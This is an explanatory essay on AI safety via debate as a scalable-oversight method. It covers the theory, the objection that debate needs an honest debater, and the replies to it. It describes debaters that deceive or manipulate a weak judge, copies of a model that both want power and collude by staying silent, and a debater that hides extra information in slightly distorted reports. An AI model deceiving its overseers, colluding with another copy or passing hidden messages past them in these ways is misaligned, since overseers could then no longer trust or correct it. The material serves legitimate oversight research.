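# Does AI safety via debate presuppose an honest debater as strong as the deceiver?

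## How debate is meant to work

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge weaker than either of them, who picks a winner, and training reinforces what the winner did. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that telling the truth would be the best way to win. Critics and defenders disagree about whether that hope assumes an honest AI system as capable as the lying one.

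### The problem

Training a model to do what people want usually requires a person who can tell good behaviour from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much the person can do. For some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, the person can show the model what to do. For others, the person can't perform the task but can recognise success. Few people could steer an oddly jointed robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed. For a third kind of task, the person can do neither, because the answer is too hard to follow or has a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be mistaken, so somebody has to check the objection. Debate continues this exchange of objections until the point still in dispute is small enough for a person to settle.

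Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate training feedback to an AI system whose work exceeds what its overseers have the skill and time to evaluate. OpenAI's plain-language announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), mentions agents that work in computer security or coordinate a large set of industrial robots. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small decisions, and its instructions omit some of the rules it ought to follow, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished project very hard to evaluate directly.

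### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the 2018 game has five rules.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

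The judge needs instructions too, and Irving and colleagues suggest something like giving the win to whoever "said the most useful true thing". The judge is a person or, to save human time, a model trained to predict a person's verdicts.

"AI safety via debate" uses the question of where to go on holiday as its running example. Alice (the usual name for the debater who speaks first) says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the debater whose turn it is sees nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali before anybody mentioned passports. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, because her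 claim was Alaska and Bali was a good enough answer to it.

That last rule keeps debates short. The full case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, far too large to show anyone. A debate follows one branch. If both debaters are strong, each steers toward the branch where the opponent is weakest, so the outcome on that branch is evidence about the branches nobody explored. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. An amateur cannot tell whether an opening move by AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, is good, but can watch two copies of the program play the game out and count the score at the end.

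### An example with sixteen numbers

The clearest example in the 2018 paper is counting primes, which works just as well with small numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The true answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The judge can add and can test a single number for primality, but will not test all sixteen. So Alice must say how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Bob points to the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice must then divide that half in the same way.

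| Range in dispute | Alice's total | True total | How Alice divides it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge now tests 9, finds that it is 3 × 3, and gives Bob the win. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she would still have had to make a false claim. Her counts for the two halves have to add up to seven, and the true counts add up to six, so at least one of hers is false. The same happens each time a false count is divided, until she is lying about a single number. If she had said six and divided it truthfully, every challenge would have ended at a number she was right about.

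Doubling the range adds only one more division. For the numbers up to 2^100 (about 10^30 of them), the debate takes a hundred divisions, and the judge still tests only one number. Debate leaves the judge with very little work, but it doesn't make the answer easier to find. Bob needs the true counts to know which half is false, and Alice needs them too if she wants to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues say the best known method of counting primes up to 2^n takes somewhat more than 2^(n/2) steps, which is around a million billion for n = 100.

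### The central claim and three hopes

Irving and colleagues rest the usefulness of debate on one claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the prime game the rules see to that, provided Bob can count. For questions about the world, with human judges, the authors call it an empirical matter. If the claim holds, they hope for three further things:

- at every equilibrium of the game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can;
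- ordinary training methods can find something close to an equilibrium and stay there;
- the resulting debaters are about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures at all.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In the prime game, a lie cannot be part of one. If Alice lies and Bob lets it pass, he would do better to challenge her. If she lies and he challenges her correctly, she would do better to tell the truth. So the only equilibrium is one in which Alice says six. Both steps assume that Bob can find the false half. If he cannot count, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice lies and Bob loses, because he has no better strategy to switch to. Irving and colleagues likewise note that debate relies on two debaters of roughly equal strength.

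In the prime game, a truthful Alice wins whatever Bob does. This makes truthfulness a dominant strategy, which is stronger than an equilibrium strategy. Li and colleagues point to a later debate protocol that guarantees only that each dishonest strategy of Alice's has some winning reply, which may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. They expect that to be harder to train for.

For trained models, the definition needs two adjustments. First, training never reaches an exact equilibrium, so people use an approximate one, in which a debater could gain only a little by changing strategy. Second, a model's weights fix its policy, the general rules of play it follows on every question, so *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines the equilibrium over policies rather than over strategies for single debates. This is why guarantees of honesty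 usually allow exceptions. For instance, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium yields correct answers to almost all questions.

The hope about training rests on self-play, in which a model plays against itself or copies of itself and training strengthens the moves that won. Self-play produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. Part of its appeal is that the opponent is never far too strong to beat. A beginner Alice needs only to beat a beginner Bob, and as one improves, the other has to improve too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have a single current language model from Google DeepMind play both parts. As Alice it solves a mathematics problem, as Bob it criticises the solution, and a weaker model, whose weights stay fixed, judges the exchange eight times.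 Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins and Bob's is the remainder, so six votes out of eight give her 0.75 and him 0.25. Training on games in either role updates the same weights.

OpenAI said at the outset that it had no theoretical assurance that self-play would lead to optimal play or correct statements. Training could also cycle, with honest debaters forgetting how to catch a liar.

The hope about capability matters because playing the game well may take more of a model's capacity than simply knowing the answer. Models trained by debate would then be weaker than their rivals, and developers would have a reason not to use debate.

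### What the PSPACE theorem assumes

The best-known argument for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can solve the class of problems known as P. If an AI system can give H a proposed solution to check, the class grows to NP. Sudoku-like puzzles are a standard example because they are slow to solve but quick to check.

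Now let Bob reply. Alice wins on question q if she has a statement x such that, for every reply y Bob could make, the judge sides with her. In symbols:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement such that, for every reply". If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include counting primes and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, as long as a description of its state stays small. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. Li and colleagues trace the idea to work on alternating Turing machines from 1981, before debate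 was proposed as a method for AI safety.

Later results suggest that the judge can do even less of the work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits a judge must read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a logical circuit, and Bob points to one gate whose value he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's value for that gate and the gate's two inputs, which is about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates.

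The complexity results rest on strong assumptions. Both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computation, and the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the truthful debater may then have to simulate exponentially many steps of a computation to defend a true answer. Irving and colleagues themselves describe these results as analogies only, and do not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

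The theorem may also model the wrong kind of advantage. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that any physical computer, however intelligent, will solve the worst cases of such hard problems. They expect an AI system's advantage over people to come more from what it has learned about the world. Even if they are right, the theorem removes one reason for pessimism, because it shows that a weak judge need not severely limit what debate can settle. But it provides little evidence about whether debate between two real models will achieve this.

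### Honest strategies, honest models, and two uses of debate

A debater plays an honest strategy if it gives the answer that its own knowledge supports and defends that answer truthfully. For the all-knowing debaters in the theorem, this is the same as giving the correct answer, but a real model can play an honest strategy and still be wrong. Usage varies, and Buhl and colleagues define honesty as outputting correct answers. An honest model is a trained system that actually plays an honest strategy.

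A strategy can exist without anyone or anything playing it. In chess, either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, but nobody knows which, let alone how. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a strategy of this kind in their 2026 paper when they define a valid debate as one in which the honest side can always force the correct outcome. Lechner and colleagues complain that most earlier theory analysed the game but not the learning, although the existence of a winning strategy does not imply that a learner can find it. In their argument for the safety of a debate-trained system, Buhl and colleagues likewise separate the claim that models able to play the equilibrium with realistic computing power exist from the claim that training actually produces them.

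The purpose of the debate also matters. The 2018 proposal uses debate to train a model. The verdicts serve as rewards that change the model's weights, and after training a user needs only the answer from step 2, without a debate. Many experiments instead let people or finished models argue before a judge and measure whether the judge's verdicts become more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes work of both kinds. In one experiment, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In another, self-play training of the debaters raised the judge's accuracy.

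Evidence from debates between finished models does not transfer easily to debate as a training method. If a judge does better after reading a debate between finished models, the arguments were informative, but the experiment did not train either model to be more or less honest. Kenton and colleagues, who did train their model, report that the main benefit of debate appeared only over the course of training, so a test on finished models could not have detected it.

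Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) propose combining the two uses. They would train both debaters by self-play with human raters, then keep the debate running after release without the raters. The user would trust the first model's output as long as the second model raised no objection.

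## The objection that debate needs the honesty it should produce

In the prime-counting game, Alice's lie comes to light because Bob can count and wants to win. If he lacks either the skill or the wish, the judge sees only a total of seven that nobody disputes. Critics of debate ask where a dependable Bob would come from, since dependable AI systems are what debate should produce. Their argument runs as follows:

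1. The judge cannot check the answer directly. So a single debate is evidence for an answer only if some debater is able to expose a lie and is trying to.
2. Either the overseers know that this debater is honest, or they do not.
3. If they know it, they could simply ask it the question.
4. If they do not know it, nothing ensures that it would expose a lie.
5. So debate is either unnecessary or unsupported.

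### What a single debate can show

Defenders of debate accept the objection's first premise. Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI by having people play the debaters, said in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that anyone who ran a debate just once would have no particular reason to believe the winning answer. A win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms.

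The evidence an answer gains by surviving a debate depends on the opponent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model proposes 100 answers, half of them false. Its opponent discredits nine in ten of the false answers and, by mistake, one in ten of the true ones. Then 45 true answers and 5 false ones survive, so a surviving answer is 90% likely to be true. If the opponent makes less effort and discredits only one in ten of the false answers as well, 45 true answers and 45 false ones survive, and survival is no evidence that an answer is true. A judge reading one transcript might be unable to tell the two opponents apart.

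The opponent also needs a motive to point out flaws. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Vojtech Kovarik imagines a debater that notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the other side's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will speak up if a confused judge declares a draw, but if confusion means that both sides lose, it will keep quiet and the judge will never hear of the flaw. Kovarik concludes that debate depends on the zero-sum rule.

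Overseers who don't know whether a particular debater is honest might still know that one of the two is. This was the setup in OpenAI's experiments with people. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) describes one debater who defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, and another who defended a clearly worse answer. Debate is useful in this case because it may show the judge which debater to believe. But the researchers could tell a person to be honest and expect them to comply, while it is uncertain whether an AI system would.

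### Perpetual motion and the "honest strategy"

A commenter using the name bhauth states the objection most bluntly, in a reply to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the safety team's August 2024 summary of its recent work. Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, responds.

bhauth starts with the limits of argument. People and neural networks both have a sense of what is likely, and "I can't explain why, but that seems wrong" is sometimes more accurate than a well-made argument for the opposite view. A debate admits only the arguments. A debater that must put everything into words may therefore reason less well than the same network would without that burden.

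In the example, an inventor has a large box that supposedly produces electricity forever, and an opponent has to argue against it in front of a boss who thinks it works. The opponent says that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss has never come across the idea or the reasoning behind it. The inventor plugs something in, the box delivers a little electricity, and the boss finds this very convincing. If the two sides then try to settle the matter by examining a sample of machines, the inventor can point to the sun and the stars, which have given out energy for as long as anyone has watched, and nobody can wait for them to burn out.

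Shah thought the opponent could break the claim into smaller ones until the boss could test one of them. bhauth doubted this because a law that covers every machine rests on concepts the boss does not have, such as potential energy and entropy. Without those concepts, the two sides would have to examine every type of machine separately.

Shah also suggested cross-examination, which means asking the inventor the question again in a different context, with no memory of the debate, to see whether the answer changes. bhauth replied that both debaters are the same AI, so anything true of one is true of the other. When Shah answered that "the honest strategy" would stay consistent, bhauth asked, "why are you assuming you have an 'honest strategy' available here?" Anyone who had one could question it directly and skip the debate. And if the difficulty is telling the honest debater from the liar,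 and only the liar changes its answers, the overseers could check for changed answers without holding a debate.

This last remark is a weak answer to the case where one debater is honest but nobody can tell which. Overseers who look for changed answers are cross-examining, so they would be keeping a large part of debate. Somebody would also have to work out which questions would catch the liar, which is the opponent's job in a debate.

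bhauth did not think that penalties for inconsistency would rescue the method either. They would give training a second goal, that a debater should keep its position on every sub-argument, and nobody had defined that goal. For instance, it was unclear whether all sub-arguments should count equally, or whether a debater could merge several into one to reduce the penalty. These are fair questions about the design of the penalty, but they do not touch the logic of the numbered argument.

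### Earlier versions

Marius Hobbhahn had raised a similar worry in 2022, in an essay on the limits of debate that he wrote in about five hours as a course project. He listed six assumptions behind debate, the last of which was "AI is not deceptive". He wrote that a debater has an incentive to convince the judge that it has found the truth, whether or not it has. If it knows much more than the judge and can accurately model what the judge thinks and likes, it can use both advantages to deceive. He compared it to a theoretical physics professor who knows a listener very well and could probably convince them of a claim in physics, true or false. Hobbhahn considered deception the biggest problem for debate because he thought it was hard to distinguish from an honest mistake and would almost surely occur once AI systems were very powerful. He withdrew most of his criticisms after a discussion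 with Shah.

The professor in this comparison has no opponent, so it illustrates well the danger of relying on a single expert adviser. To work as an objection to debate, the comparison would need a second physicist and an explanation of why that physicist would fail to speak up or fail to persuade.

Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* gives an explanation of this kind. It describes a variant of debate in which the judge scores every turn. A debater gains one point for an objection that looks decisive, and the debater it defeats loses two. Suppose that every argument, sound or not, has some reply that will fool the judge at first. Honesty is still a good policy against an honest opponent, who concedes when beaten, but if the opponent may be dishonest, honest arguments may be as open to attack as dishonest ones. So besides the equilibrium in which both debaters are honest, the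 game may also have equilibria in which neither is.

This comes closer to the numbered argument than Hobbhahn's version, because it explains how debate would presuppose the honesty it should produce. But it depends heavily on the assumption about misleading replies. After his own discussion with Shah, Demski accepted that if a dishonest debater could always find another convincing reply, the judge could not tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. He preferred to assume that such replies might always exist but would be harder to find during training.

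### Three claims in one objection

Shah and bhauth used "the honest strategy" to mean different things. Shah meant a way of playing the game, while bhauth meant something that could answer a question, which only a model can do. The numbered argument is persuasive partly because it switches between these meanings. It helps to separate three claims about what debate requires, since small changes to the prime game show that each can be false while the others are true.

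| What debate is said to require | What the claim is about | How it could fail in the prime game |
|---|---|---|
| An honest strategy exists and wins | The rules and the judge | The judge cannot tell whether 9 is prime |
| Some model already plays it | What the debaters are disposed to do | Bob can count, but lets Alice's seven pass |
| That model matches the liar in strength | What the debaters are able to do | Bob wants to expose the lie, but cannot count |

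The perpetual-motion example concerns whether an honest strategy wins. The inventor's opponent is honest, understands the physics and is trying hard, but loses because of what the boss does not know. More honest models would not help. So bhauth's best example does not address bhauth's best-known question, whether there is an honest model to begin with. OpenAI's experiments with people also tested whether honesty could win, since the researchers assigned one debater to be honest.

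Theorems about debate are claims about strategies too. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate one for a protocol in which debater A defends the claim that a program accepts a given input. A reports a probability for each step of the program's run, and debater B can stop the debate at any step to dispute the latest report. Provided that small changes in these probabilities have little effect on the program's result, the theorem covers every input x that the program should accept:

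∃σ_A ∀σ_B: Pr[the judge rules for A on x] ≥ 2/3

A has some strategy σ_A that wins at least two times in three against every strategy σ_B, whether or not any model plays it. The theorem covers only the verdict. Holland and colleagues show that A can distort its reports slightly, still win, and use the distortions to pass the judge information about something outside the question. A debater that reliably defends correct answers may therefore have other aims, so the step "they could simply ask it" needs care.

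Outside such protocols, whether honesty wins is an open question, and the answer probably depends on the subject. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that it is easy to see who won a debate about the solution of some equations, and also considers debates about where to have dinner and which of two immigration policies is better for society.

bhauth's question is about whether some model already plays the honest strategy. If the overseers had a model that they knew to be honest, they could indeed ask it. But exposing a lie takes less than general honesty. A debater that would happily lie on its own turn can still point out that 9 is 3 × 3, if it gains by doing so. What a single debate needs is a model that looks for the other side's false claims on this occasion and reports them. Shah's answer is that the prospect of winning gives it a reason to.

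An experimenter also cannot create an honest debater just by assigning sides. As *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out, a debater told to defend the true answer may not believe it. It is then arguing against its own belief, which is not an honest strategy even though the answer is true. An opponent that sincerely believes the false answer may argue just as well.

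The demand for equal strength is about ability, so bhauth's opening point about hunches is relevant. Two copies of one model know the same things, but the copy defending the truth may know it only as a hunch, while the other has a demonstration with a plug and a socket. Barnes described the same weakness to Filan. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on all its training data, and nobody can check in a debate that it did without going through the data again. Google DeepMind's team concedes in its 2024 summary that a lie only an optimal AI could refute is still a problem if the systems people actually train cannot refute it.

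### Debates between finished models

The objection that debate needs an already honest model is strongest when two finished models argue without further training. If models are instead trained through debate, the method can still work when one debate goes wrong or both debaters play badly, as long as, over many debates, the judge rewards exposing lies more often than lying. Barnes made this point to Filan. She said that a single debate gives no reason for trust, but she expected correct answers to come from training a model to win debates for a while.

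When the debaters are finished models, any tendency to expose lies has to come from their earlier training, and the overseers are holding the debate because they do not fully trust the result of that training. The zero-sum rule also loses much of its effect, because a model that lets a lie pass no longer loses reward or has its weights updated. It has only an instruction to try to win. It may well follow that instruction, but then the judge is relying on the model to do what people ask, which is a large part of what the overseers wanted to check.

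Barnes gave Filan an example where this matters a lot. One copy of a model proposes a plan, and a second copy objects that the first is recommending it because it would give the model a lot of power. During training, the second copy earns reward for making and supporting that objection. Now suppose training is over and both copies want the power. The second copy loses nothing by saying the plan looks fine. The copies are equally capable, and an honest strategy that would win may well exist, but the judge still approves the plan because neither copy uses that strategy.

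The objection is weaker for ordinary mistakes. If the first model has made one, a second model usually has no incentive to defend it, and a debate between fully trained models may well catch it. The objection is strongest when both models have the same incentive to hide something.

When bhauth wrote, Google DeepMind's published experiments were the kind most open to this objection. The 2024 summary reports debates between models that the team had not trained to debate, and it lists training the debaters as a later step. By July 2026 the team's oversight group was putting most of its effort into empirical work on debate, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

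Training does not remove the difficulty for good, because once a developer releases the two trained debaters with fixed weights, they are finished models again. When the second raises no objection to the first's answer, its silence is informative only if training taught it to object and it would still do so on the questions users ask. Buhl and colleagues include this among the four things a developer would have to show. They require that training has reached an approximate equilibrium and that continued training after release keeps the error rate from drifting upward.

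## The reply that honesty is what the game rewards

Rohin Shah answered bhauth's question about the "honest strategy" by explaining that a theorem about debate proves that answering honestly does better than any other strategy under a specified set of rules. Nobody has to find an honest model first. For instance, if a debater loses reward for being inconsistent under cross-examination, a debater that answers honestly has an advantage, so training should favour honesty.

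The same goes for the opponent, which only needs to aim to win, like Bob in the prime game. On this view, the overseers need to supply a game that rewards exposing lies, and training in that game produces honest models.

### No one has to lie

In the 2018 game, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. In a trial or a debating contest, by contrast, one side may be assigned a false claim to defend. Irving and colleagues see two advantages in letting the debaters choose. The designers don't have to define in advance what fooling the judge would mean, and they are not explicitly training a model to deceive.

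A debater may also say that it does not know. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward this, but only when the debater can defend it, since otherwise "I don't know" would win every debate. For example, Alice could claim that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets.

They admit that training a superhuman system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive, but their attempts to remove this worry seemed to make the method worse. If both debaters earned a reward for acting honestly, they could collude on lies that sound consistent, because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply.

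### A two-by-two game

A small game, made up for illustration, shows what the defenders' reply depends on. Two equally skilled debaters each choose to give either the true answer or a false one. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one gives the true answer and the other a false one, the truthful debater wins with probability p, the refutation probability. A debater's chance of winning is then:

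| The debater's answer | Opponent gives the true answer | Opponent gives a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1/2 | p |
| False | 1 − p | 1/2 |

Against a truthful opponent, a debater wins with probability 1/2 by telling the truth and 1 − p by lying. Against a lying opponent, it wins with probability p by telling the truth and 1/2 by lying. Honesty is therefore the better choice against either opponent exactly when p exceeds 1/2. In that case, two liars are not in equilibrium, because either could raise its chance of winning from 1/2 to p by switching to the truth.

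Let p be the probability that an honest debater beats a liar. At p = 0.6, a debater facing an honest opponent wins 50% of the time by telling the truth and 40% by lying. Against a liar, it wins 60% of the time by telling the truth and 50% by lying. Honesty therefore adds ten percentage points against either opponent. At p = 0.4, lying adds ten points against either opponent, so the only equilibrium is for both debaters to lie.

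A debater may not know which kind of opponent it faces. If a fraction q of opponents are honest, the advantage of telling the truth is

q × [1/2 − (1 − p)] + (1 − q) × [p − 1/2] = p − 1/2

The fraction q cancels, so the reward for honesty in this game does not depend on how honest the opponent is. The objection that debate needs an honest debater to start with therefore fails. But p must still be above 1/2, and a liar who is the better debater would lower p, so the demand for equal strength remains.

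The table also shows that when the first debater has already given the best answer, agreeing is worth 1/2 to the second debater and lying is worth 1 − p, so agreeing is better if p is above 1/2. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski had assumed that a zero-sum debate always has a dishonest player, since two debaters who agree cannot both win. Shah pointed out that if both debaters answer at the same time, both should be honest. Demski accepted that they would prefer a draw to a loss, but he was not yet convinced that the worse answer would lose.

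If p is barely above 1/2, debaters have little incentive to be honest. At p = 0.51, either of two liars could gain only one percentage point by switching to honesty, so they are already in an approximate equilibrium if gains that small are ignored. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near an equilibrium are also trying to be honest, but they call this "far from a solid argument".

Even if p, the chance that an honest debater beats a lying one, averages above 1/2, lying can still be the better strategy on some questions. Suppose p is 0.7 on four in five questions and 0.2 on the rest. The average is 0.6, but a debater that can recognise the questions where p is 0.2 should lie on them. Against an honest opponent, it would win 80% of those debates by lying and 50% by being honest. The reward favours honesty only on questions where p is above 1/2. Experimenters can measure p for particular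 judges and tasks, but this doesn't show whether training will find the better strategy.

### Why refuting might be easier than lying

Reconsidering how hard it is to refute a lie changed Marius Hobbhahn's mind about debate. His 2022 essay, *The limits of AI safety via debate*, keeps his original claims next to the corrections he added after talking to Shah. One of the original claims was that debate assumes AI is not deceptive. Shah agreed that a debater able to win by deceiving would probably deceive, but asked why anyone should expect deception to win against an equally intelligent opponent looking for evidence of it. He wrote that debate makes the more specific assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

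Hobbhahn replied with an example in which current physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The truthful debater has to establish a new theory, while the liar can argue from the physics the judge already believes. If the judge stops listening early, the liar wins. Shah granted that a short debate would reward deception in this case.

Hobbhahn nevertheless withdrew the objection. He came to think that the truthful debater could start by pointing out flaws and inconsistencies in the accepted physics, then gradually introduce the new theory to resolve them. The debater could refute a claim by exposing a large enough flaw in it, before offering a complete alternative. He concluded that, with a well-intentioned judge, debate has a real problem only when lying is no harder than refuting a lie.

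Hobbhahn's other main example was a time traveller who tells someone in 1800, "Today I played Fortnite." He thought the traveller would have to convince the judge that electricity, computers and the internet exist before getting to the video game. Shah answered that the full justification might be a tree of 2^1000 claims, but the judge follows only one branch. That branch might end at the question of whether two balloons rubbed on hair repel each other slightly. If the traveller's opponent attacks the claim about electricity and loses, it can't then move on to computers, because changing the subject loses the debate. Without this rule, a liar could keep raising objections until one fooled the judge.

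Hobbhahn's change of mind is reasonable, but finding holes is only part of what p measures. The truthful debater must also defend its own answer, and the liar can claim to have found holes in it. A judge who doesn't know the subject may not be able to tell a real hole in a false theory from an invented one in a true theory.

### Assumptions about arguments instead of debaters

Demski's essay is about these invented objections. He uses "defeater" for an explanation that defeats a proposal or an argument. Overseers cannot just train a model to produce defeaters, because it would learn to argue cleverly against almost anything, and they have no independent way to tell real defeaters from fake ones. Demski therefore assumes that if an argument is bad, there is an explanation of why it is bad, so a bad defeater has a defeater of its own, and so on at every level.

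In the discussion that followed, Shah reduced the assumptions to two:

1. Every dishonest argument has a defeater.
2. The debaters are capable of finding a defeater if one exists.

Neither assumption requires an honest debater. The first is about which arguments are available and what the judge can recognise. The second is about the debaters' ability, so it raises again the question of whether they must be equally strong.

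Shah acknowledged that his case also depended on the arguments ending. He argued that if some dishonest reply will always convince the judge, even against an honest argument, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only equilibrium. If every chain of replies ends before the debate does, the honest debater always makes the last successful point, and honesty is the only equilibrium. If most chains end but some do not, the reward usually favours honesty, though a dishonest strategy may sometimes do equally well.

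Shah also gave a proof in terms of questions and subquestions. Suppose every correct answer rests on a finite tree of simpler answers, and the judge can check the simplest ones directly and check that each group of answers supports the one above it. An honest first debater states its answer and the simpler answers that support it. The opponent must concede or dispute one of these, and the honest debater defends the disputed answer in the same way. Each dispute moves the debate one step closer to an answer the judge can check, where the honest debater wins. A debater that always wins cannot gain by changing strategy, so honesty is an equilibrium strategy for the first debater.

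Demski noticed that this proof depends on a procedural rule. Suppose the first debater says that 2 + 2 is 4 and explains why. The second says the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When the first debater asks which step of its argument is wrong, the second says it doesn't know. It says the tree behind that argument may be huge, but there must be a mistake somewhere in it, because its own argument proves the answer is 5. If the judge then turns to the second debater's argument, that debater can keep dividing it into further claims of the same kind until time runs out.

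The rules therefore have to make each debater attack the other's claims, and Shah said he preferred a version of debate that does this. He also conceded that real debates have a length limit. The proof would then hold only if every question had a tree no deeper than that limit, which he thought was presumably false. The limit matters most for difficult questions, where p may also fall because the flaws are hard to find.

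Demski's own scoring system gives a rough idea of how large the advantage of honesty has to be. In it, a defeat loses a debater twice as many points as a successful objection earns. If r is the chance that an objection to a lie succeeds and s is the chance that the liar then defeats it, objecting is worthwhile when r > 2s. Demski concluded that lying had better be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. Since some lies are easier than others, even the easiest would have to meet this standard.

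### Persuasive arguments and true ones

Eli Tyre doubts that honesty has the advantage at all when the judge is human. In a post summarising a conversation with John Wentworth, he says that debate depends on the assumption that as debaters approach perfect skill, the best strategy approaches making valid arguments for true conclusions. He tests this assumption with two comparisons.

One is public discussion, where simple false ideas often beat complicated true ones. Tyre's example is the minimum wage. The basic case for it is short and attractive, while explaining what he thinks is wrong with that case might take a slim textbook. He allows that there may be more sophisticated arguments in favour. A longer explanation gives an opponent more steps to attack, and the argument fails if any necessary step does. If the truth usually takes longer to explain, the liar has a systematic advantage.

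Length alone does not hurt the honest side in a debate that follows one branch. If the liar attacks step 57 of the textbook, the rest of the debate is about step 57, and the honest debater wins if the judge can settle it. The honest debater can lose if the judge is reliably wrong about that step. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the judge has a stubborn misconception about 2% of steps, scattered at random. A one-step argument has a 2% chance of including such a step, while a hundred-step argument has a chance of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and a skilled liar will look for one. So Tyre's point about length holds, but only if the judge has misconceptions that argument can't remove.

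Tyre also compares debate to an efficient market. Suppose people expect three times as much pleasure from another lollipop as they will actually get. Competition still brings the price down to the cost of making one more lollipop, but people buy too many. The market is efficient at supplying what customers think they want. Skilled debaters will likewise find the most persuasive argument and use it even when it is false. To be robust, debate would need a judge who is never more receptive to a false argument than to the correct reply. In terms of the two-by-two game, p would have to exceed 1/2 on every question. Tyre doubts that it does, given what he knows of human psychology.

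Tyre says he spent only a few minutes thinking about debate, and both comparisons leave something out. Public discussion has no rule that a speaker who can't answer an objection loses. One commenter added that perhaps half the problem with public discussion is that people's social goals distract them from reality.

The market comparison leaves out the opponent's incentive to correct the judge. A lollipop seller gains nothing by telling customers they will be disappointed, but a debater gains by warning the judge about a bias the other side is exploiting. That warning may not work. Irving and colleagues expect good debaters to try to influence the judge's biases, which will help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise.

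Another commenter predicted that on a complex claim, such as that running a certain piece of AI software would be unsafe, an extremely capable debater might find it about as easy to convince a person that the claim is true as that it is false. That would bring p down to about 1/2, and the reward would no longer favour either honesty or lying. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes experiments in which truthfulness improved as the debaters got stronger. This counts against the prediction at the skill levels tested, but the prediction is about much stronger debaters.

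### A contest in manipulation

A commenter raised a similar objection to the safety argument that Buhl and colleagues sketched for the UK AI Security Institute. The commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would end up conveying subtle truths to the judge, and thought a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" more likely. The commenter attributed the disagreement partly to different forecasts. The sketch is about a system that is not extremely superhuman, while the commenter expected AI to go from competent enough to help to radically superhuman in very little time.

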